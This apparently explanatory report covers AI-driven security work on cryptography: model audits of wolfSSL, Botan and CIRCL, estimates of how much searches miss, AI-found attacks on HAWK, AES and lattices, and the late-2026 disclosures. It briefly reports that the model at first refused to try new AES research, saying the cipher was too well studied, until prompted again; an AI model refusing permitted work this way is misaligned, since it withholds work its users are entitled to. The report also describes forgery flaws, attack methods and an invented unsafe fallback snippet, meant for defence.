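| Findings | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| 2 flaws in wolfSSL | Confirmed and patched |
| 3 other findings in X.509 libraries | Confirmed by the researchers and acknowledged by maintainers |
| 11 findings in JWT and SAML libraries | Confirmed by the researchers, with disclosure still under way |
| 159 applications | An initial demonstration succeeded, but researchers are still reviewing them |

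Only the first 16 findings are confirmed library flaws. Villa and colleagues say in their summary of results that they confirmed every finding they report, but they later describe the 159 applications as still under audit and triage. The 159 came from a shortlist of 300 chosen for importance. The number of real vulnerabilities among them is unknown, because an initial demonstration could be anything from a test of one internal function to an attack on a running system.

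Chai has made it easy to find candidates, but people still have to read them, and finishing that review will take a lot of work. Preparing one disclosure takes the researchers two to five hours, so preparing one for each of the 159 applications would take one person about 320 to 800 hours, or 8 to 20 full working weeks.

### Mythos Preview's audit of wolfSSL

Both of Chai's wolfSSL flaws were already in the code when Anthropic audited the library in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had initially released only to selected partners. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple procedure for such audits. They put a project in an isolated environment and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model rates the files by how likely they are to contain flaws, and each copy of it focuses on a different file, starting with the most likely. The copy reads the code, runs experiments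 and writes a report, and another copy judges whether the reported flaw is real and important.

The audit led to eight entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, according to wolfSSL. Solar Designer (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, reproduces the release notes, which credit eight flaws to Anthropic or to the security firm Calif working with Claude. Two are memory errors. The other six are logic errors:

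| Cause | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Missing checks on the type and length of a certificate's hash | Forged certificates |
| A certificate's signature went unchecked in one branch | Forged certificates |
| Missing range check on the numbers in a signature | Forged signatures |
| A 32-bit length counter wrapped around after 4 GiB | Undetected changes to very long messages |
| No minimum length for an authentication tag | A forgery that succeeds once in 256 attempts |
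| Nonce reuse with the Korean cipher ARIA | Weakened encryption |

In the last two, wolfSSL's own code broke a rule for using GCM safely, which shows that a library can misuse cryptography just as an application can.

The missing hash checks were the most serious problem. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview built a working exploit that could make a fake bank website look genuine. wolfSSL has since patched the flaw.

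wolfSSL's developers were already spending thousands of dollars a month on tests with Claude Opus and other models, and say that none of these tests had found what Mythos Preview did. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview added something to a well-tested project. It doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of Anthropic's procedure, its budget or the people who checked the reports.

One of the eight flaws was in the same function as Chai's two. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-K8YY7WWS · wolfSSL*, wolfSSL's first fix for this flaw was incomplete, and some applications that handled certificate errors themselves could still accept a forged signature. Calif confirmed this by running the same test on OpenSSL, which detected the bad signature. Calif compared libraries to confirm a flaw that a model had already found, whereas Chai uses such comparisons to search for flaws.

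Villa and colleagues argue that Chai reaches flaws that approaches like Anthropic's overlook, because the audit did not surface the two they found. This is more striking because Mythos Preview found a neighbouring flaw. But the model may have reported one or both of Chai's flaws in reports that nobody had reviewed yet. According to a dashboard from Anthropic (2026), Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by November 2, 2026, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376.

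### Botan and other libraries

Claude also found a flaw in Botan, a C++ cryptographic library, that allowed forged certificates. A function called `certificate_known` checked only whether the store of trusted certificates contained one with the same name as the certificate being checked and, if present, the same identifier. Anyone who makes a certificate can choose both. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that version 3.11.0 introduced code that relied on the function to check for the certificate itself, as its name misleadingly suggested.

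The error resembles API misuse, except that one part of the library misused another. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* credits the discovery to Claude without naming the version. A researcher validated the report by hand and showed that Botan accepted a forged certificate that OpenSSL rejected. Botan's maintainer acknowledged the report on March 27, the day it arrived, and released a fix ten days later.

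Anthropic's public list of CVEs also includes memory errors in OpenSSL, libgcrypt and NSS, the library that Firefox uses for secure connections. The list has 16 findings across those three libraries plus wolfSSL and Botan, and half of them are memory errors, which crashes and memory checks can confirm. A model's success in auditing a cryptographic library is therefore only partly evidence that it can find cryptographic flaws.

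The security firms judged 94.2% of the reviewed candidates to be valid. This figure covers all kinds of software, so it is weak evidence about cryptography in particular. Anthropic also gave priority to candidates rated high or critical, so the remaining ones may be valid less often. The firms counted a flaw as valid even if the maintainer was unlikely to fix it, for instance because the code was hard to reach. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 (12%) of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to maintainers, though maintainers may not have gotten to many of the others yet.

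Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck raises a different objection in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He points out that several flaws seemed to have patches before Anthropic reported them. In one OpenSSL case, another company, AISLE, had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. The model may still have found the flaw independently, but a count of its findings overstates how many problems would have stayed hidden without it.

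### Seven bugs in Cloudflare's CIRCL

CIRCL is an experimental library of advanced cryptographic methods from the internet company Cloudflare. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports seven bugs that AI tools found there, all of which Cloudflare has fixed. zkSecurity sells security audits and the AI audit tool zkao, so it has a commercial interest in impressive results, but Cloudflare confirmed the bugs and anyone can inspect the fixes.

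Language models with instructions from zkSecurity's experts found six of the seven, and zkao found the other. The company compared the severity that the AI assigned to each bug with Cloudflare's assessment:

| Cause | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded numbers when dividing an RSA key | Critical | Low |
| The author of a proof could choose how strictly to check it | High | Low |
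| No check for repeated messages in a combined signature | Medium | High |
| A proof check ignored a minus sign | High | Low |
| A missing shared key passed the check for one | Medium | Medium |
| Overflow and rounding when combining RSA signatures | High | Medium |
| One condition in an access rule was enough to decrypt | Critical | Critical |

Several of these were errors of arithmetic. In threshold RSA, a group of people each hold a share of a signing key, and a sufficient number of them can sign together. One step multiplies a large whole number by a fraction. CIRCL divided first and discarded the remainder, which gives the wrong answer in cases such as this:

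```
correct:  120 × 15 / 8         = 225
CIRCL:    120 × floor(15 / 8)  = 120 × 1 = 120
```

The resulting signature fails, but this is mainly a problem of reliability. The bug in the access rules was much worse. CIRCL can encrypt a message so that only people who meet a condition can read it, such as working in finance AND being in the United States. It should split the secret s into a random number r for one side of the AND and s − r for the other, so that neither side reveals anything alone. The faulty code, simplified, did this:

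```
left  = random number
right = 0
left  = s - right          # overwrites the random number with s
```

The two sides still added up to s, so legitimate users could decrypt their messages and a normal test would pass. But the left side contained the whole secret. CIRCL also wrapped every access rule in another AND whose left side every user's key satisfied, so any user could read any message. zkSecurity writes that many language models would detect the odd assignment but treat it as untidy code. zkao identified it as a flaw that broke the encryption.

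The AI rated four bugs as more serious than Cloudflare did and one as less serious. Cloudflare considers whether a bug affects its own live services, so a bug it rates "low" may still be harmful to others who use the library. The bug that the AI underrated involved combined signatures whose security depended on every message being different, which CIRCL left callers to ensure. The AI identified the attack that was possible if they didn't, but treated the caller's responsibility as a protection. Chai's researchers had found real vulnerabilities in applications caused by the same kind of assumption.

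Severity ratings were more accurate in Anthropic's larger sample. External firms agreed exactly with 88% of Claude's 1,868 ratings, but they agreed with only 170 of its 302 "critical" ratings (56%) and rated most of the others "high". A maintainer with limited time therefore has reason to be cautious about the "critical" label, even though it is the most important one.

zkSecurity scanned more than 200 cryptographic projects and collected over a thousand candidates, more than its experts could check promptly. It has not published how many were false. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* adds a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, a system that proves a program ran correctly. That flaw could let someone prove false statements, and OpenVM has fixed it. Eight confirmed bugs in two projects show that AI tools can find subtle errors in specialised cryptography, but they can't show what share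 of the thousand candidates was worth reading.

### Estimating what a search misses

Neither case reports nor scans of live projects can give a miss rate. Case reports also tend to cover searches that succeeded. If an AI tool examined 50 libraries and found nothing, its developer would have little reason to write about them. Even if the developer did, a reader could not tell whether the libraries were safe or the tool had missed their flaws.

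The overlap between independent searches gives a rough indication of how complete each one was. The release notes for wolfSSL 5.9.1 list 21 vulnerabilities and credit 13 of them to people other than Anthropic and Calif. Only two of those 13 also appear in Anthropic's public list of CVEs. Mythos Preview may have found some of the other 11, and Anthropic may not have reported them after learning that wolfSSL already knew. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that one audit, even by a very capable model, had found every vulnerability.

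Different models also find different flaws. Cloudflare, which runs its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reports that each model finds a different share of the bugs in the same target. In zkSecurity's first scans, Claude Opus 4.6 found most of the bugs and GPT-5.3 mainly checked them. When the company repeated the work a few weeks later with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the roles had nearly reversed.

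Measuring a miss rate properly requires flaws that the researchers already know about. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) sets up such a test for 48 implementations of an RSA signature check. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano helps produce 30,000 test cases from 1,500 altered descriptions of the signature format. An earlier project, Morpheus, supplies a list of known violations and a checker mathematically proven to give correct verdicts. For each known violation, the researchers see whether any test makes the faulty library accept an input that the checker rejects. The miss rate for that list is the share of its violations that no test triggers.

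As with CryptoAPI-Bench, however, a model may remember known flaws from its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore preferred to look for new vulnerabilities, but they could not know how many they had missed. Researchers could avoid both problems by planting new flaws in current libraries, much as Ami and colleagues inserted altered misuses into Android apps to test static analysers. No one appears to have published such a test for agents that search cryptographic libraries.

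## Is AI's risk to cryptography in flawed code or in broken mathematics?

A familiar argument holds that AI endangers cryptography through flawed code and leaves the mathematics alone. In premises, it goes like this:

1. When cryptography has failed, the cause has mostly been the way people used or programmed it, and seldom the underlying mathematics.
2. AI is good at reading code, and therefore at finding such mistakes.
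3. So the danger from AI lies in flawed code and not in broken mathematics.

The conclusion requires two more assumptions, because Premise 1 describes the past, when the attackers were people. The first is a forecast that AI will find flaws in code well before it finds weaknesses in algorithms. The second is that most of the harm will come from the code. If AI broke an algorithm that nobody uses, that would count against the forecast but hurt no one. Even if AI found thousands of code flaws first, a single later break of a common algorithm could do more damage than all of them.

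### How cryptography has failed so far

Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), a classic study of fraud at bank cash machines, found that most frauds came from implementation errors and bad management. The systems' designers had prepared for attackers who would try to break the cipher. One bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not tie the PIN to the account number. Thieves changed the account number on their own cards to someone else's and withdrew that person's money with their own PINs, without having to decrypt anything.

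In *Why Does Cryptographic Software Fail?*, Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014) examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE catalogue between January 2011 and May 2014. Applications that misused cryptographic libraries accounted for 83% of them, and flaws in the libraries themselves accounted for the other 17%. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) studied vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. Of these, 27.2% were cryptographic errors and 37.2% were memory errors, which can occur in any kind of program.

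These counts support premise 1 but exaggerate it. The CVE catalogue lists faults in particular products, so a new attack on a cipher usually appears as a research paper and gets no entry. Later use of a broken algorithm such as MD5 then counts as the programmer's mistake. In 2012, for example, researchers discovered that the spying program Flame had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature. Microsoft had left MD5 in use for too long, but the forgery was possible only because mathematicians had broken MD5 years earlier.

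The public record also leaves out secret codebreaking successes. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the last American successes documented publicly in detail date from the Second World War, although the National Security Agency (NSA) has employed large numbers of mathematicians ever since. Nobody outside the agency can say how many algorithms they have weakened.

A more basic problem with using this history as a guide to AI is that attackers exploited bad code because it was the easiest way in. A thief who can edit a magnetic strip has no need to break the mathematics. If AI also makes mathematical research much easier, the past balance between attacks on code and attacks on mathematics may not last.

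### Misuse that models write

AI also writes a great deal of code, although the argument is usually about AI reading it. In a study from May 2026, 36.6% of the valid Java programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote contained detected misuse of a security API. In *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (2024), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues reported misuse in about 70% of ChatGPT's answers to 48 programming tasks. The two percentages may not be comparable, so the difference is only a rough sign of progress.

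Security APIs include more than cryptographic ones, and a detected misuse shows only that the program broke a rule. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may also do better. Still, a rate above one in three is high for programs that run and look finished, and it strengthens the case for worrying about flawed code. If a developer accepts a program with such a misuse, an attacker could find the flaw with a ten-year-old static analyser and would not need an advanced model.

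Language models also help defenders, because a developer can have one check new code for mistakes before anyone else sees it. Defenders have less of an advantage with old code, because attackers can read it too and repairs are slow, as Anthropic's disclosures to open-source projects showed.

### Attacks on HAWK and on seven rounds of AES

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms. Claude Mythos Preview, which had audited wolfSSL a few months earlier, did most of the work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) distinguishes these attacks from the programming errors the model had earlier found in cryptographic libraries.

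The first target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. It is a candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. HAWK depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and an attacker has to work out how two descriptions of the same grid fit together. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would make this easier if an attacker could find it efficiently, but they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry and built a working attack in about 60 hours.

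For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At the same speed per step, the older attack would have taken roughly 28,000 years. Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack because the work still grows exponentially with the size of the key. HAWK's designers could restore the intended security by doubling the key size, but small keys were much of the scheme's appeal.

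The other result concerns AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES-128 scrambles each block in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. The best attacks on seven rounds are meet-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker computes a huge table from one end of the cipher, works back from the other end, and looks for a match. At one stage, the previous attack had to try 256 possible values and look each one up. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together with some further optimizations it made the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster.

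The attack is still nowhere near practical. The attacker must get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a trillion years on a device that encrypted a trillion a second. The attack also does not cover the full cipher, which has three more rounds.

Neither result put a deployed system at risk, but both were original research, and people contributed little of the mathematics. The researcher on the HAWK attack was not an expert in lattices and mainly helped with project management. On AES, the model at first refused to look for anything new on the grounds that the cipher was too well studied, and the researcher had to keep prompting it to attempt something more ambitious. Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing. Two researchers spent nearly a month checking the AES result, but the HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone can run it and see whether it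 recovers the right key.

Some preliminary results look stronger. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes CryptanalysisBench's developers, who report that models tested for their new benchmark also found a key-recovery attack on the cipher SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI.

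Like the library searches, these reports don't show how many targets the models failed to break. They do show that the forecast had the order right, since models found misuse and library flaws before they found new mathematical attacks. But Mythos Preview took only a few months to go from one to the other, so it was wrong to read the forecast as meaning that the mathematics would be safe for years.

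### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on cryptography meant to replace today's public-key systems. NIST's new standards include ML-KEM, which two parties use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is used for signatures. Both depend on lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which keeps the schemes efficient. Anthropic's main result is an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer solve certain problems on such lattices in quasi-polynomial time.

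The term describes how fast an attack's work grows with the size of the lattice. If an attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^(an) steps for some constant a, doubling n from 256 to 512 doubles the exponent. If it instead takes n^(c log n) steps, with the logarithm to base 2, this equals 2^(c (log n)²), and the same doubling raises the exponent by only 27%, from 64c to 81c. Larger lattices would then add much less security than cryptographers had thought.

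However, an attack's growth rate does not show how much computation it takes to break a particular key. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers who saw the work two weeks before publication, puts the number of quantum operations needed far above 2^1000 even for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations and were already impractical. Both schemes also keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by combining more components of that size, so they don't scale in the way the result shows to be weak.

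Anthropic reported no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other findings strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG expects the quantum attack to improve soon, but says it is unclear whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break in practice. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, in only slightly less than exponential time. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard certain problems are.

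The panel advised organisations to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. On December 3, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The evidence supports that confidence for now. Still, the episode is evidence that AI's effects will not be limited to code, because a model found a structural weakness in the family of problems behind those standards before most of the world had adopted them.

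### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

All of these attacks either targeted candidate schemes or shortened ciphers, or required impossibly large computations. The following week, on December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography already in use. The agencies did not consider the discoveries an "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

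According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the November lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, also called the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate threat.

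Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the standards affected by the unpublished discoveries, or said whether the discoveries break those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic are also withholding their methods and the dates of discovery. NIST's December 3 statement names no algorithms and, as Soghoian reads it, addresses only the published lattice work.

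Outsiders have tried to infer the answer from the NSA's advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, while accepting RSA as a stopgap. Most key exchange on the web uses elliptic curves, usually 256-bit ones such as P-256 and Curve25519. Valsorda, who maintains the Go language's cryptographic library, concludes that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

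This reading is plausible but far from proven. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as weak, and that none of them was approved for US national security systems anyway. The NSA may partly have been repeating its existing list. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that P-256 was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use that word differently from other people. They call an algorithm broken when any attack needs less computation than its claimed security level implies, even if nobody could run the attack in practice.

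The size of a mathematical weakness matters more than whether it is called "broken" mathematics. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. The table shows how long attacks of different sizes would take if each machine could compute a trillion steps a second and the work could be divided evenly among machines.

| Steps needed | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|
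| 2^128 | 10^19 years | 10^13 years |
| 2^100 | 40 billion years | 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | 38,000 years | 2 weeks |
| 2^60 | 13 days | 1 second |

An attack that took 2^100 steps would be a major research result but no practical danger. At 2^80 steps, only an organisation with enormous resources could use it, and it would have to choose its targets carefully. That would fit official statements that the threat is not both immediate and widespread, and Valsorda suggests a similar interpretation. At 2^60 steps, criminals could rent enough computing power to carry it out. Nobody has published the actual number of steps, or even confirmed that the attack concerns P-256.

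In confirmed cases, two companies have independently used AI to find mathematical weaknesses in deployed cryptography, which makes a lucky accident less likely. Other laboratories may follow, and what they find will depend partly on what they let their models attempt. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, including factoring and discrete logarithms, the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves. A lack of further announcements would therefore be weak evidence that the remaining algorithms are sound.

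### Where the harm would fall

People who expect most of the harm to come from code can accept all of this. Anyone who reads a program with a hard-coded key can exploit it today at almost no cost. Finding new flaws is also cheap. Chai's search of 13 certificate libraries cost $52.50 in model fees, while each of Anthropic's July attacks cost about $100,000, roughly 1,900 times as much. Neither figure includes the cost of having experts check the results, and the two projects produced very different things, but the gap is large enough to influence what an ordinary criminal would try.

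There is also no public sign that anyone has exploited the undisclosed weaknesses. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that bank accounts were not being drained (*The world is not ending*, 2026). Even Valsorda, who thinks the common curves are in trouble and wants them replaced urgently, accepts that flaws that let attackers run their own code on a computer might still matter more. Such attackers can read messages before the program encrypts them.

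One argument for worrying more about broken mathematics is that a code flaw affects only the programs that contain it, while a mathematical break affects even correct implementations. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same algorithm and 50 of them misuse it. An attacker who exploits the misuse can reach at most those 50. A break of the algorithm exposes all 1,000, including the 950 that used it correctly, and no audit of their code would have warned them.

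How many of the 1,000 would suffer depends on what it costs to recover each key. If it costs a million dollars, an attacker will go after only targets worth more than that. If improvements bring the price down to a hundred dollars, every company becomes a target at the same time. Attacks usually improve after the first one, and AI may speed this up.

An attacker can also sometimes reuse one computation against many targets. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with an older form of key exchange, in which many servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Everyone who uses P-256 also shares one curve. It is not public whether the undisclosed attack allows similar reuse, which is one of the facts that would matter most.

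A mathematical break could also expose messages recorded years earlier. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. If someone breaks the key exchange that protected a conversation in 2024, no update in 2027 can make that conversation private again. Some code flaws, such as predictable keys, have the same effect, but only for users of the faulty program.

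The claim about harm is reasonable for the near future. Most attacks on cryptography next month will probably exploit flawed code, because it is plentiful and easy to attack. The claim is unsafe as a general rule, because over several years the balance between flawed code and broken mathematics depends on how far the mathematical attacks improve and how quickly everyone moves to algorithms that resist them.

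### Patching a program and replacing an algorithm

A maintainer can usually repair a code flaw on their own. Once wolfSSL's developers had fixed the flaws that Chai found, operators could protect each affected application by installing the update. The algorithm stayed the same, so updated programs could still communicate with old ones. Some repairs do break compatibility, such as a change in iteration count that makes old files unreadable.

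Replacing an algorithm requires changes at both ends of a connection, since a bank can't use ML-KEM with a browser that doesn't support it. During the changeover, the two sides usually use a hybrid. They run an old and a new key exchange and derive one key from both results, so an attacker has to break both. The NSA had long opposed hybrids, but Valsorda notes that the agency's December guidance permits a common one that combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM.

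Signatures are harder to replace because security depends on the weakest signature algorithm a program accepts. A browser trusts many certificate authorities. If one of them signs with a broken algorithm, an attacker can forge its signature on a certificate for any website, including a bank that has already moved to ML-DSA. The bank's customers remain exposed until their browsers stop trusting that authority. Where ML-DSA isn't available yet, the NSA's guidance allows 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap.

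An executive order from June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 to replace key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to replace signatures in those systems, and until 2035 for everything else. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST set out in October to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030. By December 3, it was promising a faster timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027.

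Soghoian worries that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down. It will also produce a lot of new cryptographic code, written quickly by people who have little experience with the new algorithms. Even details that seem trivial, such as the length of a signature, can cause bugs. A signature from Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme, is 64 bytes long, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA is 2,420. A C program that reserves 64 bytes and copies in the new signature without checking its length will write past the end of the buffer.

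Code for new algorithms has already repeated old kinds of error. In 2023, researchers found that widely copied code for Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, divided secret numbers in a way that could take longer for some values than for others. An attacker who measured the time precisely could recover the key. The flaw, named KyberSlash, was in the code rather than the mathematics, and developers had to fix it separately in many libraries.

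Applications can also misuse a sound replacement. This invented example is the kind of compatibility code that a hurried developer, or a model, might write:

```python
try:
    secret = mlkem_exchange(server)
except ConnectionError:
    secret = p256_exchange(server)     # unsafe: an attacker can force this
```

The program tries ML-KEM first and falls back to P-256 if the connection fails. It passes every test and works with old servers, but someone who controls the network can block the first attempt and then attack the older algorithm. In the scan by Xia and colleagues, GPT-4 found four live projects that allowed a similar fallback. A safer version would refuse to connect without ML-KEM, or accept P-256 only for servers the administrator had listed by name.

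A mathematical break makes detectors of misuse more useful, because every correct call to the broken algorithm becomes a flaw that somebody has to find. The NSA advises operators to start by recording which algorithms each system uses. These can be hard to find, since programs also call P-256 "secp256r1" and "prime256v1", and may read the name from a configuration file.

The tools will need updating. A static analyser accepts P-256 until someone changes its rules, and a language model trained before December 2026 has learned from years of advice that recommends the curve. Without new instructions, the model could approve P-256 or even suggest it as an improvement. Developers can correct this by listing the new rules in the prompt, as Cho and colleagues did for CRYPTBARA, but until the affected algorithms are public, developers can only guess which rules to write.
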